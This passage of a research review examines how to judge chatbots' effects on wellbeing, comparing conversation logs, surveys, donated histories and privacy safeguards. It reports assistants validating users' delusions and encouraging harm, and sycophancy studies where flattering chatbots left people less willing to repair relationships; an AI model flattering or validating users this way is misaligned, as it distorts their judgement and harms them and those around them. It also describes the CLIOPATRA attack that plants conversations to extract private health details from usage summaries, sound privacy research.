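A person who regrets a message may never return to the conversation to say so. She may be busy repairing the damage or see no point in complaining to software. Sharma and colleagues examined each transcript separately, so if she opens a new conversation instead, the old one still looks like a success.

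Expressed regret is a poor basis for comparing assistants, because users of one may be more likely to return to a conversation and express it. For example, 100 users of each of two assistants might regret a message that the assistant wrote for them. If 30 users of the first return to the same conversation to say so, perhaps because that assistant keeps everything in one long thread, and only 10 users of the second do, the first will seem three times as harmful even though the two did equal harm.

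Sharma and colleagues say their rates of realised distortion are probably a lower bound, because the method misses so many cases of this kind. That would follow if nearly all the flags were right. If many were wrong, the false flags would offset some of the missed cases. Nobody has measured how many flags are false or how many cases are missed.

Some people feel no regret because they still believe what the assistant told them. In a summary of about 50 cases of realised reality distortion, users had come to believe in plots against them, in secret romantic feelings, or that dead people were still alive. Some had ended relationships or sent accusations. The consequences included lost money, legal trouble and isolation, yet most users said they still held their beliefs and expressed no regret. Realised reality distortion also had a higher thumbs-up rate than the baseline. An evaluator who relied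 on approval or regret would conclude that the assistant had served these users well.

The text of the conversation is more useful here, since it shows the assistant agreeing that a neighbour's flickering light is a signal. But it cannot always show that the user is wrong, because some people really are stalked, and a model that reads only the user's account has to guess whether it is a delusion.

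Relatives and friends may know more. In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analysed 185 reports that the Human Line Project, a support group, collected through its website. Users wrote 95 of the reports, and people who knew a user wrote the other 90, mainly close relatives (40) and partners (27). Pairs of raters with clinical experience coded what each report described.

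| Feature described in the report | Users' own reports | Reports by others |
|---|---|---|
| Social isolation | 30.5% | 84.4% |
| Loss of insight | 22.1% | 60.0% |
| Relationship breakdown | 18.9% | 47.8% |
| Chatbot validated the user's beliefs | 37.9% | 25.6% |
| Compulsive use | 21.1% | 4.4% |
| Chatbot encouraged harm | 21.1% | 1.1% |

Loss of insight means no longer recognising that one's beliefs may be a sign of illness. Morrin and colleagues suggest that people in this state are less likely to notice or report what is happening to them. A user can describe her own loss of insight only after regaining some of it, so a report made while it lasts has to come from someone else, such as her husband. Four of the second-hand reports described a death by suicide, which only someone else could report.

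Relatives see a person withdraw from the family, but they usually haven't read the conversations and can't easily tell whether she wants to stop using the chatbot. Their reports therefore complement logs well. For example, a daughter can report that her father stopped answering the phone in May, and his transcripts can show what the chatbot was telling him in April.

The two sets of reports concern different people, so the percentages do not measure how far users and relatives disagree. Relatives may come forward mainly when a case is severe. They also filled in a different form, with a direct question about whether the person had become isolated. Nobody verified the reports, and everyone who wrote one already believed that a chatbot had done harm. A relative may also mistake a new friendship or a divorce for a symptom. The raters agreed only moderately on whether a report described delusions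 (a kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The reports cannot show how common such harm is or that chatbots caused it, but they show where an evaluator could look when the user reports no problem.

### Joining logs to surveys on ChatGPT

Sharma and colleagues had no survey answers, so they could not tell whether users with flagged conversations were lonelier than other people. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* combined survey answers with conversation logs for users of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people speak to it. OpenAI compared a random group of voice users with "power users", who had been among the 1,000 heaviest voice users on at least one day. It received 4,076 survey answers and ran automated classifiers on more than three million conversations to detect signs of loneliness, dependence, affection and similar themes.

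The two groups gave similar survey answers, though power users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend and slightly more upset by changes to its voice or personality. The difference was clearer when classifiers were applied to the conversation logs. Emotional cues were generally more frequent in power users' conversations, and a small number of people accounted for a disproportionate share of these cues. Average survey answers would have hidden this small group.

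Part of that contrast may come from who answered the survey. The classifiers covered both groups' voice conversations, but the survey reached only people who saw a pop-up on the ChatGPT website and chose to respond, and voice mode was at first available only on phones. The classifier results correlated with individual users' answers, which is some evidence that the classifiers detect something real. But the survey had no wellbeing scale, so this part of the project linked logs to attitudes rather than wellbeing.

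The accompanying trial, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, did measure wellbeing. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations.

The researchers measured time from logs, so the figures did not depend on participants' memory. Participants averaged 5.32 minutes a day, but individual averages ranged from 1.01 to 27.65, so some people spent much less time than instructed and others much more. Those who spent longer ended the month lonelier and more dependent, socialised less and had more problematic use, even after Fang and colleagues adjusted for their survey scores at the start. Unhappy people's tendency to overestimate their use might have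 produced this result if the minutes had come from a survey, but it could not affect logged minutes.

These results do not show that the extra time caused the harm, because the researchers randomised the type of chatbot and not the time spent using it. Participants who had a bad month for other reasons may have talked to ChatGPT more as a result. Loneliness fell slightly on average over the four weeks, but every participant used a chatbot, so the change could have come from the season or the holidays.

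The logs may have made one of the trial's comparisons harder to interpret. Voice users had better scores than text users for loneliness, dependence and problematic use when Fang and colleagues held daily minutes constant. But the type of chatbot affected how long people used it. They averaged 4.35 minutes a day with text and 6.16 with the engaging voice, so six minutes is typical for the engaging voice but high for text. If lonelier people tend to talk longer in any given setting, comparing the two groups at six minutes compares lonelier text users with average voice users, which makes voice look better than it is. Comparing everyone assigned to voice with everyone assigned to text, whatever their minutes, would avoid this problem and wouldn't require logs.

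### Joining logs to surveys on Character.AI

The Character.AI logs mainly changed the understanding of what people used the service for. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) measured companionship use in three ways. Its 1,131 participants chose one main reason for using chatbots and described the relationship in their own words. Of these participants, 237 also donated chat histories, which language models summarised and classified.

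Only 11.8% chose companionship as their main reason, but 51.0% used words such as "friend" or "partner" in their descriptions, and 92.9% of donors had at least one conversation that the models classified as companionship. These figures conflict less than they seem to, because donors shared about 20 sessions each on average. Someone with 19 adventure stories and one talk about a bad day would count towards the 92.9% and could truthfully give entertainment as their main reason. Some of the romance was also part of fictional stories. A fair test of the survey answer would compare it with the most common use in each person's history, as the study of misreported roles did.

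Another figure in the paper also casts doubt on the 92.9%. Among donors who had not named companionship as their main use, 47.8% had at least one companionship conversation. Under the same definition, both figures can be right only if at least 86% of donors had named companionship, which is very unlikely given that 11.8% of the full sample had. The two figures probably use different definitions.

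The histories also showed what people disclosed. The survey asked how comfortable participants felt sharing personal matters, but someone who answered "very" might have had in mind work stress or something much more serious. Of the conversations with a high level of disclosure, 60.8% involved emotional distress and 18.0% involved suicidal thoughts. These figures would be useful to an evaluator even if they didn't improve a statistical prediction of wellbeing.

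The logs served as a check on the link between companionship use and wellbeing. People who named companionship as their main use had lower wellbeing (a coefficient of −0.48), as did those whose descriptions mentioned it (−0.32). Low mood could have influenced both survey answers, but it could less easily affect a model's classification of past conversations, which also showed a negative association (−0.27, with an interval from −0.46 to −0.09). This agreement makes the finding more credible, although unhappy people may be more likely to seek companionship.

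More intense use was associated with higher wellbeing in the two models based on survey answers (0.27 and 0.29), but not in the model based on chat histories (−0.08, interval −0.27 to 0.12). This difference is not evidence that logged time and reported time relate differently to wellbeing, because all three models took intensity from the survey, using a scale that combined time spent, number of chatbots and emotional connection to them. Only the measure of companionship came from the histories. The difference may mean that people who donated their chats differ from other users. Zhang and colleagues corrected statistically for who chose to donate, but participants also chose which chats to share, and no such correction can recover the conversations they held back.

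*Living with AI Companions* followed Character.AI users for longer but collected no chat histories. It surveyed 1,182 people and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who were more engaged with chatbots at the start tended to be more engaged at the end, and that later engagement was associated with lower wellbeing. They also reported spending less time with other people in person, which statistically accounted for part of the association.

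Participants reported their engagement with the chatbot, their time with other people and their wellbeing in the same follow-up survey, so low mood could have affected all three answers. Logs would have provided an independent measure of engagement, but not of time with other people.

Conversation logs would also have shown how people used chatbots during the year between the surveys. The study describes engagement as "sustained" from two measurements about twelve months apart, so a person who talked to a companion every night looks the same as one who stopped for ten months and had just gone back. The researchers ran simulations to test how much such unseen changes could affect their results, and found the results fairly robust. They recommend continuous logging for future studies. With a dated record of use and more frequent surveys, researchers could check whether people's wellbeing fell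 before or after they began talking to chatbots more.

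## Where the comparison with phones and social media fails

Continuous logging exposed errors in phone research that surveys had missed, so it is an obvious recommendation for chatbot research. But an hour with an assistant differs from an hour on Instagram, in some ways that make logs more necessary than they are for phones and in others that make them a worse guide to wellbeing.

### A log made of the user's words

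A phone log entry such as "Instagram, nine minutes" contains nothing the user said, whereas a conversation log consists largely of what the user typed, including many self-reports. If Ruth tells an assistant at 1:12 am that she has barely slept since the quarrel with her sister, the log proves that she was awake then, but what she says about the other nights could be as mistaken as any survey answer.

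Agreement between a survey and a log is therefore weaker evidence for assistants than for phones. A phone's timer is a separate source that can confirm someone's estimate of her minutes, but if Ruth's survey answers and her conversations both describe her sister as unfair, both accounts come from Ruth. Disagreement is hard to interpret too, because she might exaggerate her sister's behaviour to get a firmer answer from the assistant, or play down her loneliness to a researcher.

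Users also leave a lot out of their messages. In *ThoughtTrace*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had 1,058 people chat with one of 20 language models and privately note why they sent their messages and what they thought of the replies. One user, nervous about travelling abroad for a conference, received a standard checklist and noted that it was generic and ignored the conference. The user's next message only asked for a structured breakdown, so someone reading the log could not tell that the first answer had been disappointing.

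Leading models were poor at inferring these private notes from the conversations. Giving a model the notes as well as the conversation improved its predictions of users' behaviour by 42% in relative terms. However, the participants were doing two ten-minute tasks for a study, and having to write down a reaction may produce one they wouldn't otherwise have had.

The text still matters more for assistants than for phones because the name of the app reveals less. LinkedIn and YouTube at least suggest different activities. For *Digital Companionship*, Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2026) surveyed 202 heavy users of ChatGPT and Replika, a companion chatbot, and interviewed 30. Some ChatGPT users treated it as an emotional confidant, and some Replika users treated it as a writing assistant. An evaluator who had only app names and times could easily put both groups in the wrong category. Reading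 the conversations would correct the error, but it would not entitle the evaluator to overrule Ruth about her own reactions, whereas a timer is enough to overrule her about her minutes.

### Hours with nobody present

Session length is a weak predictor of regret on social media, and for assistants it is an even weaker measure of what matters to wellbeing. A user could spend two hours getting help with a tax return and be glad she did, or she could ask whether to leave her husband and act on an answer she read in ten seconds.

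An hour in a phone log usually means that someone was looking at a screen. That assumption fails for agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks. Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* that OpenAI's Dots have their own cloud computers and keep working after the user leaves the chat. Agent use is also growing fast. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that active users of Codex, OpenAI's agent tool, increased more than fivefold in the first half of 2026.

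The agent time logged for one user can exceed 24 hours a day. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*, by June 2026 the heaviest 1% of Codex users at the company regularly generated more than 60 hours of agent work a day, because they ran several agents at once. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that its coding agent, Claude Code, typically worked for about 45 seconds before stopping, although the longest 0.1% of turns lasted over 45 minutes. Anthropic calls duration an imperfect proxy for autonomy, since a better model may finish the same work sooner.

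The counting rule can change a person's apparent use by a factor of more than thirty. Suppose Ruth asks an agent at 9:00 am to compare care homes for her father. It runs four copies of itself for three hours each. After lunch she spends 25 minutes reading the results, then types one question at 1:30 pm.

| What the evaluator counts | Result |
|---|---|
| Running time of all four copies | 12 hours |
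| Time from her first message to her last | 4 hours 30 minutes |
| Ten-minute windows containing a message she typed | 20 minutes |

Her own estimate, "about half an hour", is better than any of these. The rule in the last row comes from METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), which used it to estimate how long seven METR staff spent working with Claude Code. The rule counts parallel sessions only once, which removes the worst distortion, but it misses time spent reading. It could also count messages sent from one agent to another as typed by a person, although METR found no obvious cases when it checked 100 messages from its most advanced user.

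METR then compared this time with a language model's estimate of how long the same work would have taken without AI. The comparison implied that staff had worked between 1.5 and 13 times as fast. METR asked several of them for their own estimates, and all were lower than the log-based figure. METR treated this as evidence that the log-based figure was too high. That seems right, particularly because developers in its earlier trial had overestimated how much AI helped them. In phone research, by contrast, researchers usually treat a gap between self-reports and logs as evidence against the self-reports.

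With agents, an evaluator learns less from logged minutes and has more need for a record of actions. Ruth can recall a bad hour on Instagram because she was there. If her agent emailed six care homes and gave each her father's diagnosis, she can't report that in a survey unless she has looked at what the agent did.

### Consequences outside the log

Much of what people regret about scrolling is the time they spent, which a log records. But people who regret taking advice usually regret what happened afterwards, and a study of shopping advice shows that this seldom appears in the conversation.

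In *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations*, Tannenbaum (2026) examined 317 conversation records and found 67 in which a user wanted help choosing or finding something to buy. The assistant suggested options or places to buy in 52 of them. The user wrote again about the same purchase in only 18, and no user reported buying anything, promised to buy it or gave up on the idea in the 47 later messages. One user came closest to a decision by rejecting some suggested accommodation as too expensive and too far away.

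Tannenbaum counts a missing reaction as unobserved, neither a success nor a failure for the assistant. The alternatives give absurd results. The assistants would have succeeded in 66 of the 67 cases if silence counted as accepting the advice, and in none if only a stated purchase counted. Another five users wrote again about something unrelated, and counting their messages as reactions would have raised the number of observed reactions from 18 to 23.

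People may follow the advice even when no purchases are recorded. Tannenbaum cites a survey from July 2026 in which 57.5% of American adults who used AI at least occasionally said they had bought something because a chatbot recommended it. The survey measured how many people had ever done this, not how often a conversation leads to a purchase. If each shopping conversation had a 2% chance of leading to a purchase, someone who had 42 of them would have a 57% chance of buying something at least once. At the same rate, a set of 18 conversations would contain no purchases about 70% of the time, even if every buyer came back to report one.

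The counts deserve little weight. The records came from Tannenbaum's company, which helps brands become more visible in AI answers and had selected the conversations for business research. About three quarters of the 67 conversations concerned accommodation, travel or leisure. An AI assistant assigned the labels, and no second person checked them. But the case for treating silence as unobserved doesn't depend on these counts.

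In METR's study of coding transcripts, the model that judged the transcripts tended to count a task as successful when the user left without complaint, which is one reason METR thinks its estimates were too high. An evaluation of wellbeing that scored silence as success would have the same flaw, and a longer log from the same assistant wouldn't correct it. Correcting it would require asking users what happened afterwards, such as asking Ruth what her sister said.

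### When the assistant changes the standard

Spending an hour on Instagram doesn't usually persuade people that the hour was well spent. But an assistant can persuade a user that she was right about her sister, and she may then use that belief to judge whether the conversation did her good. In extreme cases, users keep false beliefs without regret. Experiments on sycophancy, the tendency of assistants to flatter and agree with their users, suggest that a milder version of this can affect ordinary people.

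In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their lives with one of two chatbots. One endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial systems do, and the other was designed not to be sycophantic. On seven-point scales, people who talked to the sycophantic chatbot felt about 1 point more in the right and were about half a point less willing to repair the relationship than people who talked to the other one. They also trusted the chatbot more and rated its answers as better, by about 9% according to their 2025 preprint.

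The experiment measured what people said they were willing to do, so it isn't known whether fewer of them apologised. It also had no group that used neither chatbot, so the sycophantic one may have hardened people's views or the other may have softened them. Either way, people gave higher ratings to the chatbot that left them less inclined to make peace, and asking them that evening whether they regretted the conversation would probably be just as misleading.

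The standard can also move gradually. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial with 1,364 people, most of whom discussed personal matters with a chatbot every other day. Those with a sycophantic chatbot felt better understood and found the conversations more helpful than those with a neutral one. But they said they were less satisfied with their real-life social interactions (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70), even though they spent about as much time with other people.

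Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that effortless understanding from a chatbot leads people to expect more of friends and family. The effect was small, and they had labelled this measure exploratory before the trial. But if they are right, a lower score on any wellbeing scale that asks about relationships could mean either that someone's friendships have got worse or that she has begun to compare the same friendships with a chatbot that never gets tired of her. A log of calls and visits would show no change in either case.

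Other evidence suggests that people are harder to mislead than this. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people decisions from 30 tasks, such as investing money or sharing it with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either chatted with an AI or went straight to the final choice. The AI mostly argued for the side the participant already favoured. Even so, people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together if they had chatted with the AI than if they had not.

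Conlon and Schwardmann think that people expect flattery and discount it, but still learn from the facts in the answer. Making the AI more sycophantic weakened the effect, but left people no further apart than having no chat did. People also found the more sycophantic AI less useful and less enjoyable. These decisions were mostly impersonal, so the result may not extend to a family quarrel, where Ruth has an interest in being told she is right and the assistant has heard only her side. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that every agreeable answer distorts the user's judgement.

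Users seem to like about as much agreement as current assistants already give them and to rate an assistant lower for offering less, which would help reconcile the findings on approval. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested four versions of one model in discussions of public policy and in feedback on people's emails. On a separate test in which a simulated user kept insisting on wrong answers, a version told to put accuracy first was right 82% of the time, the ordinary version 60% and an extremely sycophantic version 9%. People found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but they did not rate the sycophantic versions significantly higher than the ordinary one.

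Naveed and Fain found no significant difference in the quality of people's finished emails or in how often they changed their opinions. But each group had about 50 people, so the studies could reliably detect only differences larger than half a standard deviation.

Confidence is no better than approval as a sign that a conversation helped. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people became more confident in their decisions after using the AI, and slightly more accurate on tasks with a correct answer. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people tried to work out a hidden rule for number sequences. Those who used an ordinary chatbot also became more confident, but those who saw unbiased examples discovered the rule nearly five times as often.

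This makes the text of the conversation more necessary, because users may not notice the flattery and so can't report it. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), people solved problems with a more and a less sycophantic chatbot, and the great majority could not tell the two apart. The text would show that an assistant agreed with Ruth eleven times in a row, but not whether it was right to agree.

### What the user would have done instead

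Regret involves comparing what you did with what you could have done instead. Most people can easily name an alternative to an hour of scrolling, such as sleeping, reading or going out. It is much less clear what Ruth would have done without an assistant. She might have asked a friend, searched the web for advice on family quarrels, written a worse message herself or let the matter drop.

People sometimes use an assistant for things they would not otherwise have done. When METR staff looked at eight pieces of coding work done with AI, they judged that about three and a half of them would not have happened without it. It makes little sense to ask how much time the assistant saved on those. Similarly, a person who tells a chatbot about a worry she would never have mentioned to anyone has not replaced a conversation with a friend.

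Even when a friend is the right comparison, a user who imagines asking a friend her exact question may be imagining a conversation she would never have had. *LLMs as Oracles* reports an experiment in which 520 people discussed a decision they were facing with a partner labelled either as an AI or as another participant. The supposed participant was in fact a language model playing a human. People asked for a judgement or a decision in 20% of their messages to the AI and 11% of their messages to the supposed human. The two partners also behaved differently, so the label may not explain the whole difference.

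The assistant may also influence how Ruth imagines the alternative of calling her friend. In another of their studies, Ibrahim and colleagues asked 592 people to discuss a personal situation with a chatbot and then to imagine discussing it with someone close to them. After talking to the sycophantic chatbot, people expected that making the other person understand would take slightly more effort, and they felt less need to discuss the situation further. If calling her friend now seems like hard work, Ruth will feel less regret about not calling, whether or not the call would have been hard.

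A log helps little with any of this because it doesn't record the conversation the user might have had instead. An evaluator can ask Ruth what alternative she has in mind, which at least makes her regret interpretable. The no-chat group in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment provides a real alternative, but only for the average participant and only for the choice the researchers decided to compare.

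### One user, several logs

A phone's operating system can record every app on the phone. A chatbot company normally sees only its own service, and people use more than one. Suppose Ruth spends 30 of her 50 minutes a day with another company's assistant. The first company's log would then show 20 minutes, which is what she told the researcher, so her inaccurate estimate would look accurate.

Shared accounts, by contrast, can make a log overstate a person's use. If Ruth's son does his homework on her account, the log will include his chats and might give a false picture of her interests. Chats that users choose not to save are a more serious problem, because people are likely to leave their most private conversations unsaved. A donated history could then include every request for a recipe but omit a conversation about a quarrel.

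Companies face a similar problem. Anthropic can follow whole sessions in Claude Code, but when another business builds its own product on Claude, Anthropic can't reliably group the separate requests into sessions. METR's coding transcripts left out other coding agents and ordinary chat. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) points out that the figures for large tasks given to Codex come from a 0.1% sample of individual users who allow OpenAI to train on their queries. Users who don't allow this may use Codex differently.

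So an evaluator with a log needs self-reports more than a researcher studying phone use does. Only Ruth can say which other assistants she uses, who else has her password, and whether she turned off her chat history before the conversation that mattered.

### What carries over

The research on phones is still useful because it shows that people remember frequent, brief acts badly. This is probably true of chatbot users too, since most of the data donors failed to name their most frequent kind of request, even though each request had taken some thought to write.

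Duration is an even weaker predictor of regret with AI agents than on social media. On social media, the gap between intended and actual use predicted regret better than logged minutes did, though the user was at least present for the whole session. With an agent, a long session may not even mean that the user was busy.

Asking users soon after the event is also still worthwhile, mainly because it can capture reactions that might otherwise be lost. On phones, asking promptly did surprisingly little to improve people's estimates of how many minutes they had spent. But the private notes collected by Jin and colleagues captured reactions that never appeared in the conversation and that users might well have forgotten by the end of the week. When an assistant gives advice, an evaluator also has to ask again once the user has seen how it turned out.

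## What privacy protection allows researchers to link

To judge whether an assistant helped Ruth with her sister, an evaluator needs the conversation, Ruth's rating from that evening, and her account two weeks later of how things turned out. The evaluator also has to know that all three came from the same person. Linking them creates a very revealing record of what she typed in private, how she felt about it, and what happened in her family afterwards.

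Privacy rules are meant to prevent this kind of linking. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, has drafted criteria for calling data anonymous. As Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) summarises them, the data must not single anyone out, support a specific conclusion about an individual, or be matchable to information held elsewhere about the same person. A dataset that matched Ruth's regret to her conversation would fail the last test. Researchers therefore have to either give up the match or get her permission to hold personal data.

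### Summaries made by the provider

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues) introduced a tool, now called Anthropic Insights, that lets Anthropic study how people use Claude without staff reading the conversations. A researcher writes a question, such as "What does the user want help with?", and Claude answers it for every conversation in a sample, with instructions to leave out identifying details. Software groups similar answers and drops any group with too few conversations or accounts. Claude then writes a short description of each remaining group, and a model checks the descriptions for private information. The researcher receives the descriptions and the number of conversations in each group.

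Clio might put Ruth's request in a group called "Write difficult messages to relatives", which contains 0.4% of the sample. Nothing would connect the request to a later conversation in which she regretted the message. Sharma and colleagues used Clio, so they could study only single transcripts.

Clio is well suited to measuring how common something is. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside groups each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations. For METR's study, Anthropic took conversations from before and after a model release so that METR could compare them. An evaluator could use the same design to test whether a new model writes fewer personal messages for people.

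The tool is less reliable for feelings. In the pilot, an Oxford laboratory studied how people felt while using Claude. Its early results link warmth from Claude with more positive feelings in users, but Claude inferred those feelings from the text. In the original tests of Clio, about 3% of conversations did not clearly fit their group's description. Those tests covered only conversation topics, and Anthropic warns against citing the figure for judgements about users' emotional state.

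The wording of a question can also lead Claude to report harms that didn't occur. If an evaluator asks how each conversation damaged the user's wellbeing, and gives Claude no way to answer "nothing notable", Claude will find fault even with an ordinary request for a soup recipe. The instructions for describing groups also slightly favour clear descriptions of harm, so Claude may describe agreement with a user as "uncritical sycophancy".

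Such errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the underlying conversations. The outside groups first tried their questions on WildChat, a public dataset where they could check the answers. Some questions that worked there still produced misleading categories when applied to Claude's users.

Summaries can also leak private information. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a copy of Clio by planting conversations in a dataset of public chats and invented medical chats. Their attacker knew each target's age, gender and one symptom. When the copy ran on Claude models, the attacker named the right illness for 39% of targets, compared with 22% for guesses made from the same facts without the summaries. These experiments left out Clio's final privacy check, but in separate tests such checks failed to detect major leaks.

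The attack became harder as the sample grew. With 100,000 chats, an attacker who knew five symptoms could infer the illness of only 2% of targets, but was always right about those.

Anthropic considers this kind of attack impractical because the attacker would not know when sampling takes place, and the planted conversations would have to be randomly selected and pass human review. It also gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from the pilot's results, and they could not. Annamalai and colleagues reply that this audit did not test their attack, and that an outside researcher or their acquaintance might know a study's design in advance.

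The privacy risk to a randomly chosen user looks small, because her conversation probably isn't in the sample. Anthropic relies partly on each study drawing a fresh sample to make its summaries safer, and says it would revisit that argument if it supported research that followed users over time. A wellbeing validation study couldn't draw a fresh sample each time, because it would need to follow the same people for months. This would remove much of the protection, since a participant's husband or employer might know she was taking part.

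### Histories that users donate

Data donation starts with the user's own copy of her records. In the EU, two rights in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) help her get one. The right of access (Article 15) entitles her to a copy of the personal data an organisation processes about her. The right to data portability (Article 20) lets her receive data she has provided "in a structured, commonly used and machine-readable format" and pass it on. The organisation normally has a month to respond.

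The right to portability is narrower. It covers only data that the person has provided and that is processed by automated means on the basis of consent or a contract. Ruth's messages plainly qualify, but it is less clear whether the assistant's replies do, and the company's conclusions about her probably don't. Under both articles, her copy must not adversely affect the rights and freedoms of other people, which is a difficulty because half of what she typed is about her sister.

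Both rights belong to Ruth, so a researcher can't use them to demand her log from the company. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) recruited 300 people who used the right of access to get their ChatGPT histories and then donated them. People outside the EU can often get their histories with an export button. The participants in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026), who lived in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, used ChatGPT's built-in export button.

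In *LLMs as Oracles*, a study of how people hand over personal judgements to AI, participants requested their chat histories and came back a day or more later to upload them. The study's tool parsed each history in the participant's browser, then sent the text through the researchers' server to Google's Gemini model, which returned a label for each message. The server held the text in memory without saving it.

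Participants then downloaded a file containing the labels, timestamps and totals but no conversation text. They could inspect the file before sending it to the researchers, or withdraw. The researchers call the tool privacy-preserving, and they kept very little data, but the conversation text still went to an outside company. The researchers told participants this in the survey and again just before the upload.

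Zhang and colleagues protected their Character.AI donors differently. A browser extension exported the chats to the donor's own computer, where she could remove sensitive passages before uploading the rest to the university. The researchers summarised the remaining text with a model on their own server and sent only the summaries to an outside model, GPT-4o. In *LLMs as Oracles*, by contrast, the outside company saw the conversations and the researchers held labels. Which arrangement a donor prefers might depend on whether she is more worried about a technology company or a university researcher reading her conversations.

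The choice of privacy protection also affects what researchers can test. Both studies could join each donor's records to her survey answers, but only Zhang and colleagues could have people check the models' summaries and classifications against the chats. In *LLMs as Oracles*, the researchers never held the donated text, so the messages that experts used to check the classifier must have come from other datasets. If a donor's answers disagreed with her labels, the researchers could not read her conversations to see which was wrong.

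Donors can still read their own conversations, however, and *LLMs as Oracles* suggests that future studies ask people to label some of their messages with what they intended and what happened as a result. On her own computer, Ruth could mark the conversations she regrets, add what her sister said, and share the marks without the text. This would link regret, behaviour and outcome with little loss of privacy, but it would miss any harm she hadn't noticed.

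### Accounts linked with consent

A provider already holds the conversations, so it can link them to survey answers without sending the text anywhere. OpenAI linked the two for *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, using a pop-up survey, and the study stored only the classifiers' labels for each conversation.

The comparison between users' answers and the classifier's labels covered only about 400 users. It showed whether answers and labels tended to agree across users, but not which was right when they disagreed about a particular user. If Ruth denied being dependent on ChatGPT and the classifier found dependence in a third of her conversations, she might not recognise her dependence, or the classifier might have misread her jokes. Someone would have to read the conversations to find out, which the study's design did not allow.

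An evaluator should also ask separately for permission to link users' survey answers to their conversations, because agreeing to answer eleven questions in a pop-up is different from agreeing to that link. In the accompanying trial, OpenAI and MIT obtained explicit consent to analyse data about individuals, and OpenAI believes users should opt in to any experiment on their emotional wellbeing.

That trial came closest to the full record an evaluator needs. The researchers collected participants' conversations, surveyed them at the end of the month, and recorded their mood after each day's session. Participants used specially created ChatGPT accounts, which kept their earlier conversations out of the study. But this also meant the researchers had no log of how people used ChatGPT before the trial, or of any conversations they had on personal accounts during it.

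Anthropic is building a looser link between survey answers and usage data. Its survey tool, Anthropic Interviewer, has Claude ask users open-ended questions. For sessions since late March 2026, Anthropic says it may combine people's answers with "aggregated, privacy-preserving summaries" of their Claude use. In April, Anthropic (2026) announced a monthly survey about work that it plans to combine with usage data. Anthropic invites a new random sample of users each month, so the survey is a good way to track shifts in opinion among users but is poorly suited to showing whether any one person became better or worse off.

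| Arrangement | Where the conversation text goes | What the researchers receive | Can they join it to one person's answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clio, in the pilot | It stays on Anthropic's servers | Group descriptions and counts | No |
| *LLMs as Oracles* | Through the researchers' server to Google | Labels and timestamps | Yes |
| Zhang and colleagues | To the researchers' server | The text that donors chose to share | Yes |
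| OpenAI's pop-up survey | It stays with OpenAI | Labels for each conversation | Yes, inside OpenAI |

### People who never agreed

Ruth can consent to share what she typed about herself, but the same conversations include details about her sister and her father's diagnosis, and neither of them has consented. Under the GDPR, organisations may process health information only on particular grounds, such as the explicit consent of the person concerned, and Ruth's consent does not replace her father's.

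Removing names gives limited protection, because other details can still identify a person. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* used a script that ran on each donor's own computer and removed names and email addresses before the upload. But suppose Ruth lives in a city of 100,000 people, half of them women. If one woman in 50 is her age, one in 100 of those has a father who needs a care home, and one in ten of those has fallen out with a sister, the description fits one person. The script would leave these facts in place, and anyone who identified Ruth would also have identified her father.

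Asking a model to remove identifying details also gives incomplete protection. Annamalai and colleagues had a small Claude model describe 100 invented medical chats under such instructions, and 53% of the descriptions still gave the person's gender and 22% the age. How much this matters depends on the subject. Anthropic points out that narrowing a group to twenty real people is much worse if they want advice on ending a relationship than if they like swimming.

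The most important effect may also be on someone other than the user. An evaluator could ask Ruth's sister whether the message mended the quarrel, but asking would reveal that an assistant had written it. In most studies, the evaluator will have to rely on Ruth's account of what her sister thought.

Researchers usually recruit only adults, as Zhang and colleagues did, but chat logs can still contain information about children. An 18-year-old who donates three years of history is also sharing messages she typed at 15. Children also appear in other people's chats. Four of the five real medical conversations from WildChat that Annamalai and colleagues print as examples concern a child.

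Excluding minors leaves a gap, since some of the tests that developers run are about teenagers, and results from adults may not hold for them. Including them is hard. Under the GDPR, a child can consent alone to an online service's use of her data from the age of 16, or from as young as 13 where national law allows it, but research ethics committees generally want a parent's permission as well. A teenager who confides in a chatbot because she can't talk to her parents is unlikely to ask them to sign a form, so studies that require parental permission will tend to miss her.

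### Who donates

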